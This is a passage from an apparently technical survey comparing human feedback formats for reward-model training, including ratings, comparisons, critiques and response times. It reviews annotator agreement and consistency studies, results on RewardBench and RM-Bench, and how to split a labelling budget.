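| Five-point rating | Similarity in form | Alpha | 0.61 |
| Five-point rating | Similarity in meaning | Alpha | 0.33 |
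| Marking errors, one translation at a time | Translations | Alpha | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Marking errors, two translations side by side | Translations | Alpha | 0.25 to 0.36 |

Agreement on comparisons ranges from 0.24 to 0.89, so the task evidently matters at least as much as the format. Song and colleagues deliberately chose translation systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder. People also agreed much more about whether two answers looked alike than about whether they meant the same thing, even on the same five-point scale.

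The highest agreement figure is partly due to how agreement was measured. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a seven-level scale, if one annotator finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, the penalty is only a ninth of the maximum, although the two would give opposite labels to a reward model trained on winners alone. Agreement figures also rise if a project first removes the labels that differ most from the rest.

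Song and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison of formats, because the same translators judged the same texts in every format. Choosing the better of two translations produced barely more agreement than marking errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors in two translations side by side produced more agreement than either, especially from English to German. The researchers suggest that people who mark errors weigh accuracy and style more explicitly than people who only pick a winner. But picking a winner cost about a third less.

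### Asking the same person again

Agreement between people mixes annotator noise with persistent disagreement, which a developer can separate by asking the same person twice. Few projects do so.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

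If every change was a reversal, a person departed from her usual choice about one time in five, the two rounds shared 0.10 bits per pair, and a single comparison carried about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. These figures are rough because some of the changes may have been to "about the same". The gap between "much" and "slightly" suggests that the grades contain some information about how firm a preference is, but there were so few pairs that the gap could be due to chance.

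Other studies measure the consistency of scores:

| Format | What one person judged twice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparison | Answers to her own questions | 68% on the same side |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Nearly identical chatbot conversations | 80% less than 15 points apart |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Harmfulness of requests with the same meaning | 71% no more than 15 points apart |
| Five-point rating | Similarity of two answers | 100% within one point |

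The five-point figures come from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which reversed the order of the two answers before asking annotators again. On a five-point scale, two people choosing scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. Even so, the annotators were far more consistent with themselves than their low agreement with one another would suggest, so they probably meant different things by similarity.

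In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases in which one annotator had rated very similar texts on a 0-to-100 scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, then gave 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. In 17% of the cases where two requests had the same meaning, the annotator's scores differed by more than 30 points.

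Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers don't reflect a preference at all. Someone who has no opinion about a greeting still has to move the slider somewhere. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whichever aspect they happen to notice. When asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, a chatbot gave a neutral answer, which one annotator scored at 87 and later at 54. She may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive. A developer who treats the difference as random noise would average the two scores and get a number that describes neither reaction.

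The noise may not cancel out, either. In the harmfulness data, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data too permissive, but they leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Part of the pattern could come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

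### How consistent are written critiques?

Critiques are harder to check for consistency because two reviewers can make the same point in different words. The translators in Song and colleagues' study came close to writing critiques when they marked each error in a translation, named its type, and rated it as major or minor. Different translation systems often make the same mistake when translating the same sentence, so the researchers could check whether a translator treated the mistake the same way each time.

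| Language pair | Same error marked alike, one translation at a time | Same, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 27% | 68% |
| English to German | 45% | 79% |

When the researchers also required the same category and severity, the figures fell only slightly, to 24% and 40% for one translation at a time. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from whether and exactly where translators marked an error, rather than how they classified it. The improvement partly carried over to translations they hadn't seen side by side, perhaps because comparing texts had made them more alert.

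A learner should therefore be careful about inferring anything from what a critique leaves out. If a nurse criticises one answer for omitting the daily limit but doesn't mention the same omission in another, she may have missed it. A developer can reduce such gaps by showing reviewers two answers at once or giving them a checklist of faults.

Reviewers may also disagree with each other's critiques. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), some people wrote feedback on chatbot answers and others edited the answers to follow it. Bad edits often arose because the editor disagreed with the feedback. In a sample of these cases that the researchers inspected, the feedback was usually right. The researchers suspect that editors preferred not to see problems that would take a lot of work to fix.

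There is no well-known figure for how often a reviewer would raise the same points about the same chatbot answer on another day. A developer could measure this by asking reviewers to critique some answers again a week later, without seeing their earlier comments, and counting how many of the original points recur.

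## What happens when systems are trained on different formats

Suppose a developer trains one chatbot on comparisons and another on ratings, and people prefer the first. The comparisons may have been more informative, but the people who made them may also have been more careful, or the developer may have spent more on them. A fair test of two formats has the same people judge the same items for the same amount of time, and uses the same final measure of success.

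The final measure is the hardest to get right because it also has a format. Suppose two chatbots answer ten questions, and a nurse scores every answer from 1 to 7. The first chatbot gets a 7 on eight questions and a 1 on the other two, where it gives dangerous advice. The second gets a 6 on all ten. The first wins 80% of the comparisons, but the second has the higher average score (6.0 against 5.8).

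### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 crowdworkers score chatbot answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in pairs and could choose a tie. For each of 500 pairs, the researchers combined three workers' judgements in each format and checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison. They did the same for 42,000 pairs with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the annotator.

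| | Crowdworkers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 41% | 42% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Most of the conflicts that the paper reports between the formats, on about 60% of pairs, therefore involve ties. Agreement is still poor. The formats agree on 41% of pairs, while two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins as the crowdworkers' would agree on 33%, so kappa is only about 0.11.

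Some of the conflict must be annotator noise, and the study doesn't show how often a second panel using the same format would disagree with the first. The two formats produced opposite winners more often when the answers were close in quality. But the workers' explanations suggest that the two groups also looked for different things. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the livelier one, and one of them called the other answer "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored each answer on its own checked it against the rules, and they gave the lively answer 2, 1 and 2 and the other 4, 4 and 5.

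Whether people see two answers together may matter as much as the kind of feedback they can give. Bansal and colleagues collected scores on the same seven-point scale in two ways, with the answers in a pair scored either together or separately. The two sets of scores conflicted on 58% of 500 pairs.

### When the evaluation uses the same format as the training

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on labels from GPT-3.5, because they had too few from humans. They paid $150 for 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B. The researchers measured how often that answer beat one from an older OpenAI model.

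When people compared answers, a randomly picked answer won 33.9% of the time, the answer chosen by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and the answer chosen by the one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people scored each answer separately, the gain over a random pick was 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. With 553 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 2 points, so the comparison-trained model did better when people compared answers, but neither model was clearly ahead when people scored them separately.

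The pattern was clearer in a second experiment, which used a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Reward model trained on | Win rate, judged by comparison | Win rate, judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted to comparisons | 45% | 46% |

The reward models in the first and last rows learned from winners and losers in the same way, and the researchers counted only which answer scored higher, so neither the training method nor the size of the scores can explain why the models change places. The difference must come from the labels. A likely reason is that whatever draws a judge's attention when two answers appear together, such as liveliness, influences both the training labels and the final verdict.

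*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark with much newer models, has a similar problem. It tests whether AI judges can predict which answers real users liked or disliked. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did no better with scales of four to seven points, or with separate scores for several qualities, than with a plain good-or-bad verdict. On the simple scales they recognised only 43% to 59% of the answers that users disliked. *UXBench* warns against concluding that users' experience is itself either good or bad, since the plain verdict has an advantage because it matches the like and dislike buttons.

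### The same annotators, using both formats

In a better-matched test at NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators score two answers to a prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged each pair. The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. The comparisons still added some detail, because when two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

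The team trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers.

| Training labels | Correct on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with a margin for strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences weighted more | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

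Ratings and weighted comparisons are effectively tied, since chance can move such scores by at least half a point. Discarding preference strength lowered the score by about a point. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method uses everything the annotators recorded.

That conclusion holds only for RewardBench, which doesn't measure whether a system has learned how much better one answer is than another. The researchers also don't report how long annotators spent on each format, and the annotators always scored the answers before comparing them.

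The reward models also differed in a way that RewardBench doesn't measure. The ratings-trained model gave scores that usually stayed between 0 ("not helpful") and 4 ("perfectly helpful"), so a developer could discard every answer that scored below 3. The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and each score was meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

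Using the strength of preferences made almost no difference when the team trained chatbots with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the chatbot scored 52.8 when trained only on which response won and 52.9 when stronger preferences counted for more. By contrast, chatbots trained against the team's best reward model scored 58.6 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 85.0 with another. Two studies comparing formats could therefore reach opposite conclusions only because they used different algorithms.

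### What the follow-up studies found

The same group stopped using RewardBench within a year. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the benchmark as close to saturated, with the best models scoring above 95%, and lists clues that reveal the correct answers. In the mathematics questions, for example, the right answer tends to appear in a box and the wrong one after the heading "Answer". For some other questions, GPT-4 decided which answer counted as correct, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

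NVIDIA's best model from the earlier study, which combined ratings and comparisons, did much worse on a newer benchmark. It had scored 94.1% on RewardBench after a final adjustment, but scored 70.7% on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, it was correct 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

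Results on RM-Bench can also vary widely within a single format. HelpSteer3-Preference contains more than 40,000 graded comparisons from two companies' annotators. A reward model trained on the English portion got 71.1% of the hard pairs right, while one trained on the multilingual portion got 80.0%. The cause is unclear because the two portions differ in their annotators, prompts and languages, but the gap is far larger than the one between ratings and comparisons in the earlier study.

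Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, tested approval labels that name a specific standard. They started with written critiques of the same answers that HelpSteer3-Preference annotators had compared. A language model turned each critique into yes-or-no verdicts, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The researchers kept a verdict only if every other annotator who had critiqued the answer made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million verdicts to about 100,000. They then trained a reward model to judge, yes or no, whether an answer to a prompt meets a given standard.

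| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparisons | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| One yes-or-no label: is it helpful? | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes-or-no labels on named standards | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Same, but asked only about accuracy in the test | 81.9% | 70.9% |

JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Reward models trained on labels for named standards scored highest on both JudgeBench and RM-Bench. Their lead was largest on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where they scored 80.5%, against 64.2% for models trained on comparisons. Models trained on comparisons scored higher on the easy pairs, where the better answer also looks more impressive. Length presumably has less effect on a reward model's scores when the model judges one named quality.

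Part of the improvement came from telling the reward model, during the test, which standard suited each category of question. Without that help, its lead over comparisons fell to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench (last row of the table). JudgeBench has so few tasks that a 2-point difference could be due to chance.

The second row is more surprising, because a single approval label did at least as well as graded comparisons even though it allows fewer possible messages and depends on each annotator's own threshold. But the labels were unusually clean, because an answer was labeled helpful or unhelpful only when all three annotators agreed. This removed many borderline cases where a strict and a lenient annotator would have disagreed.

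Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot. Its score on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the named standards and to 47.5 with comparisons. This test is less fair than the one in the table, because the reward model for the named standards reasoned step by step before each verdict, which took roughly a hundred times as much computation.

### Making the same ratings coarser

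A researcher can keep the items, people and labelling time identical by collecting detailed ratings once and then discarding some of the detail. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, did this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a chatbot's answer was toxic. The researchers converted these ratings to a three-point scale, and to a two-point scale that left out neutral ratings. They trained seven language models on each version with DPO.

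Training on the five-point version reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on the two-point version. Keeping every person's rating had a larger effect, reducing toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote, as one would expect if a vote hides the minority's judgement.

This design measures the value of detail that people have already given, but it doesn't show how they would have responded with only two buttons. Someone who chose "neutral" would have had to pick a side or skip the question, and that limit might have changed how she read the answer. The two-point version also has fewer labels, which may account for some of the difference.

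### Simulated feedback in control tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, avoided differences between people by simulating the person giving feedback. In ten tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or merging onto a motorway, a program that knew the true reward gave six kinds of feedback. It gave ratings from 1 to 10, compared short clips, demonstrated good behaviour and corrected clips. It also gave *descriptions*, each stating the average reward for a group of similar moments, and compared pairs of such groups. The researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 labels of each kind, then used it to train an agent.

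| Feedback | Without noise | As noise increased | With fewer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Competitive on several tasks | Reward model lost much of its accuracy | Agents did noticeably worse |
| Comparisons | Competitive on several tasks | Reward model lost much of its accuracy | Agents held up relatively well |
| Descriptions | Usually among the best | Most stable | Agents did noticeably worse |
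| Demonstrations | Best on a swimming task | Less accurate from the start, but changed little | Agents did worse |

Despite their name, the descriptions were unlike written critiques, so their success is weak evidence of how well critiques would work. Each description gave the learner the exact average reward of a particular kind of moment, whereas a rating summarised up to 50 steps with one of ten numbers. No person could supply 10,000 exact averages. The formats therefore differed in the effort they required and the information they carried, even with the same number of labels.

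Metz and colleagues' results on ratings and comparisons partly conflict with Christiano and colleagues' early experiments, in which simulated comparisons worked better than exact scores on robotics tasks. The difference may be because the exact scores varied widely in scale, while Metz and colleagues kept every rating between 1 and 10 by sorting rewards into ten bins of equal width.

Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the underlying rewards, scaled so that they affected every format to a comparable degree. This fairly tests which format tolerates errors best, but people don't make equally large errors in every format. Shah and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, ordered items less accurately when they scored them than when they compared them directly. A developer would have to measure the noise in each format before using the simulated ranking of formats. Moderate noise even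 improved some of the trained agents, particularly those trained on corrections, possibly because it stopped the reward model from relying too heavily on pairs that were nearly equal.

An accurate reward model did not guarantee a good agent. In a task with a four-legged robot, the learned rewards closely followed the true ones, but the agents performed poorly. With a humanoid robot, some agents came close to expert level even though their learned rewards did not match the true ones well. Language models can show the same mismatch. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the multilingual reward model scored higher on RM-Bench than the English one (82.4% against 79.9%), but the chatbot trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena-Hard, against 87.0 for the one trained with the English model. Researchers who compare formats only by the accuracy of the reward model may therefore choose the wrong format for the finished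 system.

### Stars and thumbs in recommender systems

In three studies, published in 2017 as *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems*, Cena, Gena and colleagues found that the rating scale itself affects how people rate. A fixed formula, such as counting four or five stars as a thumbs up, is therefore not the best way to convert ratings between scales that differ in features such as the number of levels or a neutral midpoint. Recommender systems often change their scales, and a service that compares ratings from before and after a redesign may mistake the effect of the new scale for a change in users' tastes.

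Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down in April 2017. The company said many users had misread the stars beside a film as an average of other people's ratings, when they were a prediction for that user. It also reported that thumbs had produced 200% more ratings than stars in a test.

Three times as many ratings could more than make up for the detail lost in each one. By Kluver and colleagues' estimates for film ratings, three thumbs carry about 1.27 bits and one rating on a ten-point scale carries 0.81. But those estimates come from other users and a finer scale than Netflix's, and the extra thumbs may have come mainly from people who already rated a lot. More importantly, a count of ratings doesn't show whether anyone received better recommendations. To find out, Netflix would have had to compare what the two groups of users watched and enjoyed afterwards.

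In April 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs-up so that users could distinguish titles they loved from those they merely liked. The company said this would help it make more specific recommendations. The button restored one distinction that thumbs had removed, while keeping the scale short. It added no detail about dislike, since a mildly boring film and an unbearable one still get the same thumbs down.

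### Where the studies agree and conflict

Only Ali and colleagues held all four conditions constant. They did so by simplifying one set of ratings, so nobody in their study used the coarser scales.

| Study | Same items | Same people | Same labelling time | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Wins, judged in both formats |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Which answer is better |
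| Wang, Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Which answer is better |
| Ali and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Toxicity |
| Metz and colleagues | Same pool of behaviour | Simulated | No, same number of labels | True reward |

In these studies, comparisons did not always train better systems than other formats did. Ratings worked as well as comparisons when the same people used both formats and in several simulated tasks, and clean approval labels did as well on RM-Bench. The choice of annotators, the removal of doubtful labels and the training algorithm often affected the results more than the format did.

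The findings conflict most sharply on whether ratings and comparisons agree. Bansal and colleagues found barely more agreement than chance, while Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA found a correlation of 0.90. Differences in study design would widen this gap. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons from separate groups of people, whose tastes might have differed. The NVIDIA annotators scored two answers and then compared them, so they could remember their scores and choose accordingly. The NVIDIA team also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed pairs on which these still differed widely. These steps raised the agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa, from 0.49 to 0.84. The 0.90 correlation therefore describes careful annotators on fairly clear cases, and a developer who collects ratings from one group and comparisons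 from another should expect agreement closer to what Bansal and colleagues found.

The studies also had different results on whether written reasons help. In the 2024 NVIDIA study, a model that learned to write the annotator's justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one that learned only to name the answer scored 90.0%. In the 2025 study, training on yes-or-no verdicts extracted from critiques worked better than training on comparisons. The earlier model learned to imitate free text from only about 6,600 pairs, while the later one took a named standard as an input and learned from short verdicts that several people had supported. This fits the experiments on training with critiques, in which how the learner used the text mattered as much as the text itself.

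The largest gap in the evidence is about trade-offs. The human studies mostly measured which answer is better or how often one chatbot wins, so they can't show whether a system trained on any format learned how many dull poems people would accept in exchange for one correct dose. The payment experiments were designed to measure this, but the same people stated the payments and gave the final verdicts. A stronger test would assign annotators to formats at random, give each group the same number of paid hours, and train every system with the same algorithm. A separate group would then choose between the finished chatbots after seeing how each one behaves across many prompts, including its rare serious errors.

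## Combining formats within a labelling budget

Skalse and colleagues proved that two feedback formats that miss different information leave less ambiguity together than either leaves alone, but a developer has to pay for both from one budget. Some extra feedback costs almost nothing to collect because the interface can record it while people choose.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to measure strength, with a model from psychology. A person gathers evidence about two options until the balance reaches a limit on one side. A utility gap of $u$ pushes the balance towards the better option, while noise pushes it at random. If $a$ is the distance to the limit, which is larger for more cautious people, then

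$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a consistency of $2a$. In the second, $\tanh$ is close to 1 for large gaps, so the time is roughly $a/u$. With $a = 1$, the formulas give these values:

| Utility gap | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
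| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

Doubling the gap in value between two options from 3 to 6 halves the decision time but barely changes the choices. In simulations based on three real datasets, a learner that used decision times as well as choices misidentified the best option less often. Decision times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak.

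People can also be slow to choose for other reasons. The model assumes that each person spends a fixed time reading, which is plausible for two pictures of snacks but not for two chatbot answers of different lengths.

*ResponseRank* tested response times on MultiPref, the dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of chatbot answers. The method ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains a reward model to score the preferred answer higher in each comparison, with wider score gaps for stronger preferences. Because annotators work at different speeds and longer answers take longer to read, it ranked times only among comparisons of similar length by the same annotator. The researchers also tried other signals of preference strength, and averaged each result over 30 training runs.

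| Signal of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None, winners only | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's label, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no more useful than a random order, and both were worse than using the winners alone. The times correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Annotators also had to add other labels and written justifications, which lengthened the recorded times.

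Hard trade-offs also slow people down. Si notes that comparisons are difficult when the options differ in ways that people can't easily weigh against each other. A nurse may need a minute to choose between a curt answer with the right dose and a kind answer that is vague about the dose, even though the choice matters a lot to her. An annotator who clicks without reading will answer quickly and so appear to have very strong preferences.

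Agreement was the best signal, and with it the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the score from winners alone. But collecting four judgements on each of 70 pairs takes 280 judgements, while collecting one on each of 100 pairs takes 100. Agreement is therefore cheap to use only if the developer already has several judgements of each pair. Like any choice share, it may also be a poor measure of how much better an answer is.

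### Asking which pair is easier

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of preferences from choices alone. Its *distinguishability query* shows a person two pairs of behaviours. The person says which pair's behaviours are easier to tell apart, then picks the better behaviour in that pair only. If a larger utility gap makes behaviours easier to tell apart, the first answer shows which pair has the larger gap.

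One such question would have been enough for the assistant to choose the traveller's train. The first choice is between missing the wedding and arriving for the dinner, which differ in value by *b*. The second is between arriving for the dinner and arriving for the ceremony, which differ by 1 − *b*. If she finds the first choice easier, *b* is above 0.5 and the assistant should book the direct train.

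*Comparing Comparisons* reports that the method learned faster than earlier ones on benchmark tasks in which robots learn to move or handle objects, and that people found its questions easier. Short robot clips suit the method because people can watch four of them quickly. Reading four chatbot answers takes about as long as making two ordinary comparisons, so the developer learns which pair has the larger gap but identifies only one winner instead of two.

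The method also depends on why a pair is easy to judge. As with choice shares, a typo may be easier to spot than a wrong dose without mattering more. Asking annotators "Which difference matters more?" would address this directly, but they would still need enough medical knowledge to notice the wrong dose.

A developer can also learn more from ordinary comparisons by choosing which pairs to show. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study people whose utility is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and brevity. They prove that a learner that does not select the pairs can often predict new choices without being able to recover the weights, even if people make no mistakes, whereas a learner that selects the pairs can recover them. For example, if the more accurate answer is always the shorter one, the learner cannot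 infer how people trade accuracy against brevity. The developer can instead pair a longer, more accurate answer with a shorter, less accurate one, and adjust the lengths until the person's choice changes.

The pairs near that point are also the hardest to judge. In the experiments in *S-EPOA* (2024), people made more mistakes when two clips of robot behaviour were closer in quality, and the paper warns that methods for finding "informative" pairs can make this worse. Feng and colleagues' selection method therefore balances how informative a question is against how easy it is to answer. A developer who needs the difficult pairs should budget for several judgements of each.

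### A few questions about value

A developer can also ask directly how much an option is worth. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, calculate how many such questions an election needs if every voter's full ranking of the $m$ candidates is already known. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask a voter for the value of her first choice. Suppose it is 100.
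2. Find how far down her ranking the candidates are still worth at least half as much. With eight candidates, ask about the fourth. If it is worth 70, ask about the sixth. If that is worth 40, ask about the fifth. If that is worth 55, the first five candidates pass.
3. Do the same for a quarter of the top value, then an eighth, and so on.
4. Give each candidate the lowest value that its band allows, and give 0 to those below the last band.
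5. Add up these values over all the voters and choose the candidate with the highest total.

With $k$ suitably spaced cut-offs, each voter answers about $k \log_2 m$ questions, and the method guarantees a distortion of at most $2m^{1/(k+1)}$. If $k$ is about $\log_2 m$, each voter answers on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions and the distortion stays below about 4, however many candidates there are.

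Amanatidis and colleagues also analyse a simpler method in which each voter gives the values of her top $\lambda$ candidates. This method guarantees a distortion of at most $1 + (m-1)/\lambda$. The table compares the two methods' guarantees when both use the same number of questions.

| Candidates | Questions per voter | Guarantee, top candidates only | Guarantee, search with cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
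| 100 | 50 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 183 | 56 | 3.9 |

The search is worthwhile only when there are many candidates. Even then, a distortion of 4 means the chosen candidate could provide as little as a quarter of the best achievable utility. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that asking on the order of $\log m$ questions would also keep the distortion constant.

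Zhao and colleagues apply this result to language models, treating prompts as the voters and strategies as the candidates. They conclude that a small amount of cardinal data can make up for what comparisons lack. But the number of questions in the theorem is per voter, which here means per prompt. With 100 strategies and 1,000 prompts, asking 50 questions about each prompt would take 50,000 questions, so a developer would have to use a sample of prompts. The theorem also covers only a single election with one winner, whereas a language model can use different strategies for different prompts.

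In this theorem, an accurate answer is the option's value on a scale that starts at 0 and means the same for every voter. If each answer is only between half and twice the true value, the guarantee still holds but is roughly four times weaker. Stated payments are one attempt at such a scale, but they have the problems of wealth and exaggeration described earlier. Zhao and colleagues suggest flagging especially poor answers or stating the size of some preferences, but leave open how to calibrate these signals.

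Amanatidis and colleagues also prove that yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this option worth at least twice as much as that one?", can keep the distortion constant, again with on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions per voter. This result assumes that each voter's values add up to the same total. If the voters are prompts, that assumption gives a question about a drug dose the same weight as a request for a birthday poem, which removes the difference that the hospital cares about most.

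### Fitting one utility function to several formats

A developer who has collected several kinds of feedback can fit one utility function to all of them, with a separate noise model for each format. Metz and colleagues draw on *reward-rational choice*, a 2020 framework by Jeon and colleagues that treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of possible messages or behaviours. It assumes that the person is more likely to choose options with higher reward, and a *rationality coefficient* sets how reliably she does so.

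The learner then looks for the utility function $u$ that maximises

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{i} \log P_f(m_{f,i} \mid u, \theta_f)$$

where $m_{f,i}$ is the $i$-th message in format $f$, and $\theta_f$ contains that format's noise level and any thresholds. For example, suppose people choose answer A over B 73% of the time, approve of A 73% of the time and approve of B 50% of the time. With logistic noise, both formats imply a gap of 1. The thumbs also show that B is exactly at the threshold for approval, which the comparisons could not reveal.

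If people instead approved of A 88% of the time, the thumbs would imply a gap of 2. The learner can reconcile the formats by assuming that people are twice as consistent when they use thumbs. This explanation is reasonable if the thumbs imply gaps twice as large for every pair. But if they do so only for long answers, a single noise level per format cannot account for the difference, and the thumbs may be measuring something else.

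If a learner assumes the wrong noise level for a format, it gives one format too much influence. Suppose it estimates a gap as 1.0 from comparisons, with a typical error of 0.2, and as 2.0 from ratings, with a typical error of 0.4. The best weighted average is 1.2. If the learner wrongly believes that the ratings have a typical error of only 0.1, its combined estimate rises to 1.8.

The simulations in *ResponseRank* show how much a wrong model can worsen a learner's estimates. The learner received 50 comparisons with response times, and the researchers measured how closely the sizes of its estimated utility gaps followed the true ones, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). One method converted times into gaps with a fixed formula, while another used only the order of the times within each group of annotators.

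| Method | All annotators equally fast | Speeds differ between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fixed formula for times | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Order of times within each group | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The fixed formula did best when it was right and far worse than choices alone when it was wrong. Using only the order was slightly less accurate when the formula was right, but avoided the failure when it was wrong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) instead uses a training objective designed so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned rewards, though large errors still can.

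As a simple safeguard, the developer can fit the utility function without one of the formats and use it to predict the feedback in that format. If adding the format makes predictions of feedback in the other formats worse, the developer should correct the added format's noise model or leave that format out.

### A budget worth 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 plain comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported that stating a payment took them 6–10% longer, so the same money would buy about 9,100 to 9,400 comparisons with stated payments. The smaller sample increases the typical random error by only 3–5%. Collecting payments is worth this extra error if the developer has to make trade-offs between prompts, but not if the system only has to pick the best answer to each prompt.

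The split below is an illustration, not a recommendation from any study. It assumes that a payment adds 8% to the time and that a critique takes five times as long as a comparison.

| Share of budget | Task | Labels | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Judge new pairs and state a payment | 4,600 | Which answer is better, and by how much? |
| 15% | A second person judges some of these pairs | 1,400 | How often do people disagree? |
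| 15% | The first person judges the same pairs again a week later | 1,400 | How often do people contradict themselves? |
| 10% | Judge new pairs with "no preference" and "cannot say" buttons | 1,000 | How often would a forced choice hide a missing preference? |
| 10% | Write critiques | 200 | What do the other labels leave out? |

The developer gets about 5,600 different pairs instead of 10,000, which increases the typical random error by about a third. In return, the repeated judgements measure the average persistent disagreement, $\tau$, with a standard error of about 0.03. This is precise enough to decide whether the chatbot should adapt to its users at all, but not to classify each pair.

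The extra response options can also make learning faster. In one simulation in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a learner that used four possible responses lost an average of 0.03% of the possible utility per decision after 25 questions, while two methods that did not use the extra responses lost 1.2% and 1.8%. The extra responses were just as useful when the learner had to estimate the noise curve instead of knowing it in advance.

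Two hundred critiques are too few to train most systems, but they can reveal a missing category. If annotators would mention a certain fault in 2% of critiques, there is a 98% chance that it appears in at least one of the 200. The developer can then add a button or checklist item for that fault and collect labels on it more cheaply than through critiques.

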